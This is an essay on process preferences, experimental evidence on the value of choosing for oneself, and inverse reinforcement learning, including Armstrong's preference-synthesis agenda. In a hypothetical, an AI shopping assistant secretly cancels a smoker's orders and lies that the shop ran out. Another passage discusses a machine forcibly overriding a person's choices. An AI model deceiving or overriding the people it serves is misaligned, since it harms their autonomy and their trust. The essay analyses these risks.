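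In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave an example in which a finer description seems reasonable. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates independence. If the two gifts are equally good, replacing one with the other in half of the cases shouldn't matter, so the coin toss should be just as good as giving the treat to Benjamin.

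Suppose Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. His mother refuses because she has already tossed. Gustafsson's rule of Decision-Tree Separability forbids her from taking account of how she reached this point, but most people would think she is right.

We can make the mother's preferences fit a utility function by including fairness in the outcomes. If a child getting the treat has a utility of 1 when the mother simply hands it over and 2 when the child wins it in a fair toss, then the toss has an expected utility of 2. Her preference for the toss then no longer violates the independence axiom.

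However, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that a person can rank every lottery over the outcomes. One of these lotteries is certain to end with Benjamin getting the treat after a fair toss, but a toss he is certain to win isn't fair. The mother therefore has to rank a lottery that nobody could offer her, and nothing she does could reveal how she ranks it. The smoker would have the same difficulty with a device that guaranteed she would quit of her own accord.

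The AI researcher Rohin Shah applied the objection to machines in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was answering an argument that starts from the claim, which Thornley disputes, that incoherent agents follow worse strategies than they could. On this argument, a very intelligent machine would notice any such mistake that people could notice, so it should look coherent to us. Some people had concluded that it would therefore pursue goals in the world. Shah replied that one can construct a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the machine does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 to all the others. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function built this way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function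 that rates exactly that history above all others.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, since any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument but contends that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One connection appears when we limit what a utility function may depend on. If a robot's utility function may depend only on where things end up, and not on the robot's own movements, it can't reward twitching for its own sake.

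The objection also applies to the solution to the smoker's case. Her preferences fit a utility function once the outcome included whether she was forced, but if the same method can make anyone's preferences fit one, we learn nothing about her from the fit.

### Which differences may count?

The philosopher John Broome answered the objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

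In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Maurice can escape the cycle by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is different from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule allows this only if it is rational to care about the difference, so whether Maurice's preferences are transitive depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason.

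The rule gives plausible answers in the other cases. The mother may distinguish a treat won in a fair toss from one she hands over, because fairness is a good reason for a preference. The smoker may distinguish quitting freely from being forced to quit. But the academic has no evident reason to care which post she turned down to become a full professor, so her preferences remain cyclic.

The drawback is that we can no longer use the axioms alone to judge whether someone is irrational. We first have to decide what it is reasonable to care about, and people disagree about that. For example, someone who makes Allais's choices violates independence only if it is unreasonable to feel worse about winning nothing after turning down a certain million. Many people like decision theory because it seems to require only that a person's preferences be consistent, whatever her aims. Broome argued that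 this position is unstable, because any set of preferences is consistent unless we limit which differences between outcomes may count.

A weaker rule would let the person decide which differences matter to her. This rule can also find choices inconsistent, because people often admit that a difference doesn't matter, as the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study did when they made their conflicting choices agree. However, people may invent a difference to defend a choice they have already made. The weaker rule still seems better for someone who wants to serve the smoker, because that depends on what she cares about rather than on whether a philosopher would approve. Broome's rule is more useful for judging whether she is rational.

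Under either rule, we can test the claim that a utility function represents someone if we choose which features of the outcomes count before we look at the person's choices. Suppose we describe the smoker's outcomes only by whether she quits or smokes, and whether she does so freely. That gives four outcomes and six pairs. If she always prefers one option in each pair, she could answer the six comparisons in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking of the four outcomes. The other 40 contain a cycle, so no utility function on those outcomes could represent her. If we instead allow new outcomes for every comparison, a utility function can fit all 64 patterns, and her answers can't disprove the claim.

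Fixing the features also lets us predict the smoker's next choice, which we can't do with a function that we fit to each choice after she has made it. For example, the function with 4, 0 and −3 implies that she would reject her doctor's suggestion if she thought it had a 30% chance of persuading her and would otherwise end in a locked cupboard.

### Who decides what counts as force?

Someone has to define "forced" before a utility function can depend on it. A locked cupboard is an easy case. It is harder to say whether the smoker quits freely if her husband threatens to leave her, her employer offers her a bonus, or the government doubles the price of cigarettes.

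One could replace the choice between "freely" and "forced" with a scale f from 0 (freely) to 1 (forced). If her utility falls steadily with pressure, quitting has a utility of 4 − 7f, which is worse than smoking freely when f is above 4/7. But somebody has to decide whether a threat of divorce is 0.5 or 0.6, and this determines whether she is better off with the threat or without it.

A person's actions alone don't show whether she acted freely. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to talk to. He wakes up and gladly stays, without trying the door. He would act the same way if the door were unlocked. Locke concluded that the man stays willingly but is not free to leave. To distinguish the two cases, a history must also include what would have happened if he had tried to leave.

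The definition of "forced" is especially important when the pressure is hidden. Suppose an AI shopping assistant acts on the smoker's function, but counts her as forced only if she complains. It could cancel her cigarette orders and tell her that the shop had run out. She would stop smoking and blame the shop, and the assistant would record a score of 4 when the true score was −3. Under this definition, deceiving her scores higher than openly refusing to order cigarettes, because she would complain about a refusal.

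A broader definition would avoid this by counting any deliberate influence as force, even if she didn't know about it. But then the assistant wouldn't tell her that smoking causes cancer, since that might influence her. A sensible definition has to distinguish informing her from manipulating her, and that depends on facts such as whether the information is true and whether she would object if she knew why the assistant was giving it to her.

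Consent can also change over time. The smoker may ask a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes and refuse to give them back, then beg for them on Friday. The friend is helping her do what she chose if Monday's request counts, but forcing her if Friday's does. A function on histories can encode either rule, but choosing the right one requires deciding which of her wishes should have authority over the other.

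Each added distinction also makes the function harder to learn. With ten yes-or-no facts about the process, such as whether she consented, whether she knew and whether she could have reversed the decision, each end state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. That is too many to ask her about, so a designer has to assume that most of the facts don't matter, or that they matter in the same way in every situation. Alternatively, the designer could ask people whether they approve of a coercive action itself, without first defining force.

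The −3 in the smoker's function is invented. A woman who minded force only slightly might have a 3 there instead, and would then rather have her family lock the cigarettes away than carry on smoking. The right number for a real person depends on how much she would give up to make a choice herself, which economists have tried to measure in experiments.

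## How much do people value choosing for themselves?

A smoker may refuse her family's help because she doubts it will work, not because she particularly wants to decide for herself. To measure a process preference, experimenters therefore have to let people give up a decision while holding fixed what they expect to get. People may also keep a decision because they overrate their own abilities or dislike the risk of relying on someone else, and either can look like a wish for control.

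### Paying to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants and gave one member of each pair the right to choose a project for both. Whoever chose the project could also pay for effort, which raised the project's chance of success by a known amount. The first participant set the effort she would make if she kept the right to choose, and the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to let him choose instead. He set his effort without knowing her minimum. If his effort met it, he chose the project, and otherwise she did. She should therefore have been indifferent between choosing and letting him choose when his effort exactly equalled her minimum.

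Each of these possibilities is in effect a lottery. Suppose she had a 50% chance of a prize if she kept the decision, and would let her partner decide only if the chance rose to 60%. The researchers later asked how many points she would accept in place of each lottery when there was no decision to make. If she said 90 for the first and 105 for the second, she had required an extra 15 points in value to give up the decision. On average, participants valued the lottery they had required from their partner about 17% more than the one they got by deciding themselves. A large majority put some value on the decision itself.

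Overconfidence can't explain this result, because the odds depended on effort, not skill. A dislike of risk can't explain it either, because it already affects the sums a participant names for both lotteries.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used bets that depended on skill, but measured how confident people were in that skill. Each participant previewed quiz questions that she and an anonymous partner would answer later, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She could earn more by giving honest estimates. She then made a series of choices between betting on her own answer to one question and betting on her partner's answer to another, with either bet paying $20 if the answer was correct and nothing otherwise. If she gave herself a 50% chance and him a 55% chance, betting on herself lowered her expected winnings by $1 (5% of $20). Because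 the possible payoffs were the same, even someone who disliked risk had no reason to choose the less likely bet on that account.

If participants had always followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bet.

People varied widely around that average. In the working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported a smaller gap, 59.9% compared with 56.3%, among 86 participants. For 69 of them, a single price for control could account for every choice. On a conservative count, the average price among these 69 was 62 cents, but hardly any of them had a price close to that. Forty-five had a price of zero, 18 paid about $3 on average to bet on themselves, and six paid to rely on their partner.

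Most of those who liked control chose it when the two bets were close, but not when it meant taking a clearly worse bet. When the chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, nearly everyone took the better bet. When they differed by ten points or less, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their estimates implied 53.8%.

### What are people paying for?

Participants might bet on themselves to avoid uncertainty, since they know less about their partner's abilities than their own. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants their partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's confidence in his answer, and how many previous participants had got the question right. The average premium per person did not fall, but the premium calculated from the group's pooled choices was only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute the low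 pooled figure to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partner against their own estimates. The group had about 26 people, so the result could easily have been different by chance.

People might also value making a decision because it gives them power over another person, or independence from that person. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested both explanations and ran Bartling and colleagues' experiment again, this time in France and Japan. As in the original experiment, people valued making decisions for its own sake, but neither power nor independence explained why. This surprised the researchers, who had expected independence to matter.

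Whether people would pay to keep decisions from an AI system may depend on why they pay to keep them from other people. If they dislike being under another person's power, the premium might vanish when the alternative is a machine. If they simply like to rely on themselves, it should remain. Participants in the original experiments gave up their decisions to other people, so we can only guess how large a premium, if any, they would pay to keep them from a machine.

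Experiments with teams suggest that how much people value choosing for themselves depends partly on how they reach a decision. Teams whose members agreed easily valued keeping the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often not at all, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. Perhaps people are reluctant to give away a decision they have just fought over, although quarrelsome teams may also differ in other ways.

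### Doing less when someone sets a minimum

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied how people respond when someone else restricts their choices. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received twice the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum transfer or leave the choice unrestricted.

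A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so control could only help the principal. Most agents instead gave less under control than they did when free. The averages depended on the minimum:

| Minimum | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 27 | 25 |

The mildest restriction reduced gifts the most. This doesn't show that agents resented the strict one less, because a minimum of 20 prevented them from retaliating by giving 5.

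Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people in 2012. They largely confirmed that some agents gave less under control. But the loss was usually too small to outweigh what principals gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. The original experiment therefore probably overstated how much this reaction hurts principals.

Most of the agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they took the restriction as a sign of distrust. When later experimenters had a third party with nothing to gain impose the restriction, the bad reaction disappeared, which it shouldn't have if people mainly minded having fewer options. The reaction also disappeared when a minimum applied to both people instead of one. In these experiments, people seem to have objected more to what the restriction implied about them than to the restriction itself.

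This helps explain why the smoker might resent her family's locked cupboard but not a fire at the village shop. It also means her family could reduce her resentment without giving back any cigarettes, for example by giving up smoking with her.

### Opposing a policy one agrees with

A government can steer people without removing any options, for instance by enrolling them in a savings plan they are free to leave. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States about imaginary policies of this kind.

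In the first study, 1,117 students imagined a workplace plan that automatically saved 8% of their salary at an attractive interest rate. Some could choose to join. Others learned that the government had required employers to enroll everyone, but they could opt out. In a second study, students compared two ways of encouraging healthier eating, a phone app with nutritional information and a rule that restaurants must list their healthiest dishes first. A third study compared green labels on healthy food with background music that unconsciously steers people away from unhealthy food.

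| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join the savings plan themselves | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in if the government enrolled them | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Disliked government enrollment, among those who would join themselves | 59% | 26% | 42% |
| Preferred the app even if reordering menus worked better | 37% | 35% | 21% |
| Preferred labels even if music worked better | 61% | 67% | 55% |

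The third row is closest to the smoker's attitude. These students wanted the plan and would have signed up for it, but many of them disliked having the government sign them up. The first two rows suggest that some would even refuse a plan they would otherwise have chosen. In the first study, Arad and Rubinstein compared different groups of students, so they can't identify which individuals would have changed their minds. Some students may also have suspected that a plan the government had to push was a bad one, which would be a belief about the outcome.

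The comparisons between methods avoid that problem, because students knew how well each method worked. Those who preferred the app were accepting a smaller improvement in public health to avoid a method they disliked. Almost half of them would still have chosen it even if it were at least 12 percentage points less effective. Most of the health benefit they gave up would have gone to other people, however.

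Hardly anyone objected to the goal of healthier eating. In Germany and Israel, the students who objected to the music were mainly those who thought it wrong to influence people without their knowledge. In the United States, worries about personal responsibility and about where such policies might lead mattered more. Students in Israel and the United States objected less when employers played the music than when the government required it, but in Germany this made no difference.

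These answers are hypothetical, so they are better evidence of what people object to than of what they would give up to avoid it. A student loses nothing by saying she would leave a good savings plan on principle, and a real employee may never get round to filling in the form to opt out. Arad and Rubinstein note that an earlier study found no change in people's behaviour when researchers told them about a default.

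### Wanting fewer options

Other people want to be restricted, provided they can ask for it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, paid participants to pay attention to a tedious task. The temptation was to give up some of the money to read a sensational personal story from someone else in the room. Beforehand, each participant ranked three situations: having no access to the story, choosing whether to read it, and having to read it.

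In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people who expect to resist but find resisting unpleasant rank these situations in that order. The older model can't account for this ranking because it assumes that people restrict themselves only if they expect to give in. Between 23% and 36% of participants ranked the situations this way, depending on how strictly Toussaert counted, while only 2.5% ranked them as the older model predicts.

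The same ranking could come from someone who thinks they might give in, so Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do. Nearly all of those with this ranking expected to resist. She also assigned the situations by lottery, so some people with this ranking faced the choice they had wanted to avoid. Only one of them read the story, compared with over 20% of the other participants who had the choice. Participants overall did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

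*Information and Temptation* (2023) found a similar pattern with information that people would rather not have. Almost half of the participants ranked their options in a way that implied such information tempted them, though few of these later made choices that conflicted with their plans. But people don't always want fewer options. Toussaert cites an experiment by Dean and McNeill in which people choosing between sets of work contracts showed no preference for the smaller sets.

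Outside the laboratory, people can restrict themselves with a "commitment device", an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible to change their minds later. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported offering 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was the restriction, and 202 of the clients (28%) opened one.

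Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something similar with smokers in the Philippines in 2010. Smokers could deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the deal signed up. Smokers who were offered it were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points (0.03 ÷ 0.11).

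According to *Temptation and Self Control: Evidence and Applications*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, there is arguably little evidence of demand for commitment in the field. Behavioural economists designed most of the formal commitment devices, and few people use them. But low take-up doesn't show that the other 89% of smokers wanted to keep their options open. Some may have wrongly expected to quit without help, and others may have been unwilling to risk their savings on a test they might fail. And unlike an empty cupboard, a contract that fines a smoker still leaves her with cigarettes to resist.

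Toussaert concludes that policies restricting temptation could do more good than economists usually assume. A smoking ban, for example, might spare former smokers the effort of resisting. This is plausible, but her participants ranked the restriction for themselves before they got it, and Arad and Rubinstein's study of students shows that people may dislike being given something they would have asked for. To find out whether a ban would make a particular smoker better off, one would have to measure both how much that smoker wants the restriction and how much they dislike having it imposed.

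### Is there a fixed price of being forced?

The smoker's utility function would be simpler if force always cost her the same amount, but the experiments give little support for this.

The experiments don't show whether people would pay a fixed amount to choose for themselves or a share of what is at stake. Owens and colleagues always used a $20 prize, so a participant who gave up $2 might have been paying a flat $2 or a tenth of the prize. For a decision worth $100,000, she would pay $2 to make it herself in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

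The price also varies between people, and it can be negative. A large majority of Bartling and colleagues' participants valued the decision for its own sake. In the quiz experiment, however, only about a quarter of those with a consistent price paid anything for control, on the conservative count, and some paid to avoid it. One person's price may be fairly steady over a short time, since a single price could explain all the quiz choices of 69 out of 84 people. But they made those choices within an hour or so, so the choices aren't evidence that they would pay the same next year, or for a decision about their health.

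A more serious problem with assigning a fixed value to choosing for oneself is that people's reactions to a restriction depend on who imposes it and why. Agents who gave less when their partner imposed a minimum did not react the same way when a neutral third party imposed it. Israeli and American students minded the music less when it came from an employer. Toussaert's participants would have seen the same restriction as a benefit. A designer who measured how much the smoker values choosing for herself by her reaction to a government savings plan would have little idea how much she would mind a locked cupboard at home.

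One could replace the fixed value of choosing for oneself with values that depend on who intervenes, whether the smoker asked for the intervention, whether she knows about it, and whether it suggests distrust. That fits the evidence better, but there would soon be too many values to ask her about, so a system acting for her would have to infer most of them from what she does and says.

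## Can a machine infer conflicting preferences and combine them into one utility function?

A smoker who buys cigarettes may want to smoke, or she may be trying to quit and failing. A system that acts for her has to work out both what she values and how well her behaviour serves it. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, uses her behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score for what she does in each situation. It normally assumes that she acts rationally, apart from random mistakes. Without some assumption of this kind, a machine could not learn anything about what she wants, however long it watched her.

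### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her good sense, biases and weaknesses. Her behaviour π is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if

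p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong give the machine an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it already knows π. It can predict everything she would do, so further observation has nothing to add. Even so, at least three absurd explanations fit:

- A fully rational planner always takes the action with the highest score, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else.
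- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest score, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
- An indifferent planner ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour regardless, and the reward function gives 0 to everything.

Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes every Friday, tells her doctor that she wants to quit, and refuses her family's offer to lock the cigarettes away. If she is fully rational, she wants to do all of this, including what she tells the doctor. If she is anti-rational, she hates all of it and fails at everything she attempts. If she is indifferent, she wants nothing. Most people would say that she wants to quit in her own way but is bad at resisting cravings. All four explanations predict the same purchases and words. Asking her which is right doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour that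 all four can explain.

The smoker's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because every one fits it when paired with the indifferent planner. Acting on a guess is therefore risky. The regret of a course of action is how much worse it turns out, by a given reward function, than the best one available. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever a machine does in this position, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

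Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which choices are best. If the smoker were known to always choose optimally, the machine could narrow down her rewards by observing her in enough different environments. But new environments don't necessarily help when her degree of rationality is unknown.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

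When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour is a million characters long. No explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces that behaviour. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they are barely longer than the program. To build the fully rational one, a programmer only has to add a line that scores the program's output as 1 and another that picks whatever scores highest.

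The explanation most people would give is probably more complex, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, as in Slovic and Tversky's study of Allais's problem. They call this part of their case a conjecture, since nobody has precisely defined a reasonable explanation.

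Their conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. One can reverse both parts of any explanation by making a planner that aimed for high scores aim for low ones and changing the sign of every score. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. A machine that prefers simpler explanations therefore can't tell whether the smoker's reward function favours quitting or opposes it.

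One could invent a programming language in which the true explanation was a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, according to an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Requiring only a simple reward function or only a simple planner also fails, because the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners.

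### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation. They call them "normative assumptions" and argue that designers have to build some into any machine that learns values.

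Some assumptions are too strong. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", which means that they choose better options more often, according to the formula

P(buy) / P(don't buy) = e^(u(buy) − u(don't buy))

If the smoker buys cigarettes on nine Fridays out of ten, the ratio is 9, and a machine that uses this formula will conclude that buying is worth about 2.2 more to her than not buying. The machine thus treats a regular failure as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that the assumption of noisy rationality can fail this way because people's mistakes are often systematic. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that an assumption weaker than noisy rationality, but stronger than simplicity, will be enough to infer preferences.

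They suggest looking at how a person reaches her decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet, either because she wants to win his money or because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by losing. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice worked out her chance of winning from the cards, she probably wants the money. If she worked it out from Bob's confidence and called because she expected to lose, she wants to flatter him. Her reasoning distinguishes the two cases, provided that an observer can tell which parts of it refer to the cards and which to Bob.

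Separating what a person wants from how well she pursues it can also lead a machine to override her choices. Suppose a machine infers that the smoker's reward function gives 1 for quitting and 0 for smoking, and that her planner gives her a 40% chance of quitting if left alone. Leaving her alone is then worth 0.4 and forcing her to quit is worth 1, so the machine would force her. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* says in another appendix that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". The smoker's earlier utility function gave 4 for quitting freely, 0 for smoking freely and −3 for being forced to quit. With those values, leaving her alone is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and forcing her is worth −3, so the machine would leave her alone. A machine that recognises people's mistakes therefore has to get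 their process preferences right as well.

### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda sets out a way to turn one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, describes the method as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inference.

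Armstrong starts from "partial preferences". A person has one when she compares, in a mental model, two situations that differ in one respect, such as whether she is rich or poor. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. Armstrong defines her preferences as these comparisons, and this is his main normative assumption rather than something he claims to have discovered. The definition avoids the planner–reward result because two people who behave identically can still have different mental models.

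People have few mental models in mind at once, so the machine has to infer what a person would think if asked a question. Armstrong limits the machine to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. "Would you rather have a cigarette after dinner tonight, or not?" would qualify, but an hour-long story about lung disease would not. The limit matters because questions can create preferences. Some of the Cornell students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar ideas may no longer apply.

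The machine then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to new situations, so a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Next, the machine puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because preferences rarely conflict completely. His example is an altruist with murderous impulses, who might do charity work and play violent online games.

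At this stage, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, but they don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. To avoid circular references, Armstrong orders meta-preferences so that each applies only to preferences below it.

A person may also have preferences about the method itself. For example, a philosopher might want her considered principles to count for more than her impulses. The machine combines these preferences by the standard method and uses the result to adjust how it combines the rest. Armstrong accepts "simple preferences should get extra weight" as a preference of this kind, but not "my utility function should be simple", because the second concerns the result and not the method.

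Some preferences apply to themselves. For example, "Give less weight to all simple meta-preferences" is a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. Armstrong thinks logical tools could handle outright contradictions, but he leaves the problem of self-reference unsolved.

Armstrong's method produces a function that describes the person as she is, with mainly her factual errors removed, whereas Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would idealise her. If someone smokes only because she wrongly believes it keeps her slim, the function will include her wish to be slim but not a wish to smoke. If she is selfish, the function will include her selfish preferences, unless she has meta-preferences against selfishness.

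### Combining a craving with a wish to quit

Suppose the smoker's partial preferences about tonight are a craving with a weight of 3 and a wish to quit with a weight of 2. If smoking satisfies only the craving and abstaining satisfies only the wish to quit, then

U(smoke) = 3, U(abstain) = 2

and the machine concludes that she should smoke. But she also has a meta-preference against the craving, which halves its weight:

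U(smoke) = ½ × 3 = 1.5, U(abstain) = 2

Abstaining now scores higher. For this to happen, the meta-preference had to reduce the craving by more than a third, though it didn't have to remove it. If it had reduced the craving by only a fifth, smoking would still have outscored abstaining by 2.4 to 2.

The method allows many ways for a meta-preference to act on other preferences. In Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, which uses the example of an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, a meta-preference can reduce another preference by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Subtracting 1.5 from the craving would have the same effect as halving it, but subtracting 3 would remove it, which halving could never do.

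The robot also prefers a method that penalises uncertain preferences by subtracting the standard deviation of its answers from each weight. Suppose the smoker wants this too. She always gives the craving the same weight, but her answers about quitting vary with a standard deviation of 1. Abstaining then falls to 2 − 1 = 1 while smoking stays at 1.5, so smoking ranks higher again.

Armstrong's example gives the standard method a default weight, so that a preference about the method only partly replaces it. Abstaining leads by 0.5 under the standard method and trails by 0.5 under the method the smoker prefers, so a weighted average of the two results would favor smoking only if her preference about the method outweighs the default. The designer has to choose the default weight, because nothing in her mind determines it. Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because he wants an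 adequate utility function rather than a uniquely correct one. But in a close case like this one, they determine whether the machine favors smoking or abstaining.

### Where process preferences go

Armstrong separates preferences about the world from "identity preferences", which concern what kind of person one is. For example, he wants some people to understand black holes, but he also wants to understand them himself. He calls preferences about how one achieves something "gratifications" and counts them as a type of identity preference. A chess player, for instance, may want to win with a brilliant move. The smoker's wish to quit by her own choice would also be a gratification.

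Armstrong suggests that identity preferences may need a formula other than a sum, because they seem more fragile. In a sum, a large gain in one preference can make up for the complete loss of another. Suppose a clinic that locks a smoker in would score 5 for her health and 0 for making her own choice, while a slower programme that she controls would score 2 for each. The clinic wins on the sum, by 5 to 4. If each plan counts only as much as its lower score, the slower programme wins by 2 to 0. Armstrong proposes a smoothed version of this minimum, though he thinks the person's own trade-offs should ultimately decide.

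The utility function can depend on the history of the world and of the person, including whether anyone forced her. This is the same solution as defining utility on whole histories, and it has the same difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as force.

### Why aim for a utility function?

Armstrong wants to build a utility function because he expects it to be stable, though he doesn't think that people have one. Preferences that don't fit a utility function may change under the kind of pressure that Grace describes, and nobody can be sure where they will end up. He would rather start with an adequate function than hope to drift into one. A designer can also move a utility function from a person to a machine, or from one situation to another, more easily than other kinds of goal.

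Stability is a reason to remove the smoker's cycles, if she has any, but a weaker reason to fill the gaps in her preferences, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy can keep its gaps without losing anything. The robot example shows what can go wrong when a method fills the gaps. The robot has no preference between leaving a blue egg on the conveyor belt and leaving it elsewhere. The method therefore gives both groups of situations the same average value, which means assigning positive values to some positions on the belt, although the robot only dislikes seeing eggs move along it. Armstrong admits that these values are odd. They disappear in the example because the robot has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. A person without such a meta-preference would be left with rankings that came from the method rather than from her.

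Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single number hides the possibility that some values can't be compared. Another critic of the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object, because some of what people want from a machine concerns how it makes decisions. For example, a designer who wants the machine to accept correction would have to translate a judgment about its reasoning into a score for states of the world. Each translation can introduce errors, and a very capable machine might find and exploit them. Armstrong's histories can represent this wish because they can include the machine's decisions, but that doesn't make it easy to represent correctly.

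Armstrong accepts that a real machine could only approximate his function, which depends on answers to millions of questions that nobody has asked. He argues that even a poor approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. For example, people can easily tell that they don't want a machine to end all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, so a very intelligent machine should be able to work that out too. His argument is plausible for obvious disasters, but it depends on the machine having the right definition to approximate.

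### Unfamiliar cases, bad principles and being told what you want

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, questioned the step that extends partial preferences to new situations. For example, he values positive conscious experiences, but he has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He didn't see how standard machine learning could work this out. He suggested that people tackle such questions by doing philosophy, so a machine might have to learn to do philosophy too.

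Armstrong replied that the difficulty arises in an earlier step, where the machine works out what a person's concepts refer to. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. But placing the problem in an earlier step doesn't make it easier, and it arises even for much simpler concepts. When a purple cube arrives on the conveyor belt, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a new bin between the other two. All three fit its existing preferences. Similarly, the smoker may object to a locked cupboard but never have considered a vaccine that makes cigarettes unpleasant.

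Dai also worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that a method relying on them would make the results permanent. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences. That may be sensible, but somebody then has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them would presumably disagree.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by Charlie Steiner, similarly objects that people often state principles for weighing their preferences that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Each extra layer of meta-preferences therefore made Steiner trust the result less. He also thought the method had too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but larger models and more computing power later worked better.

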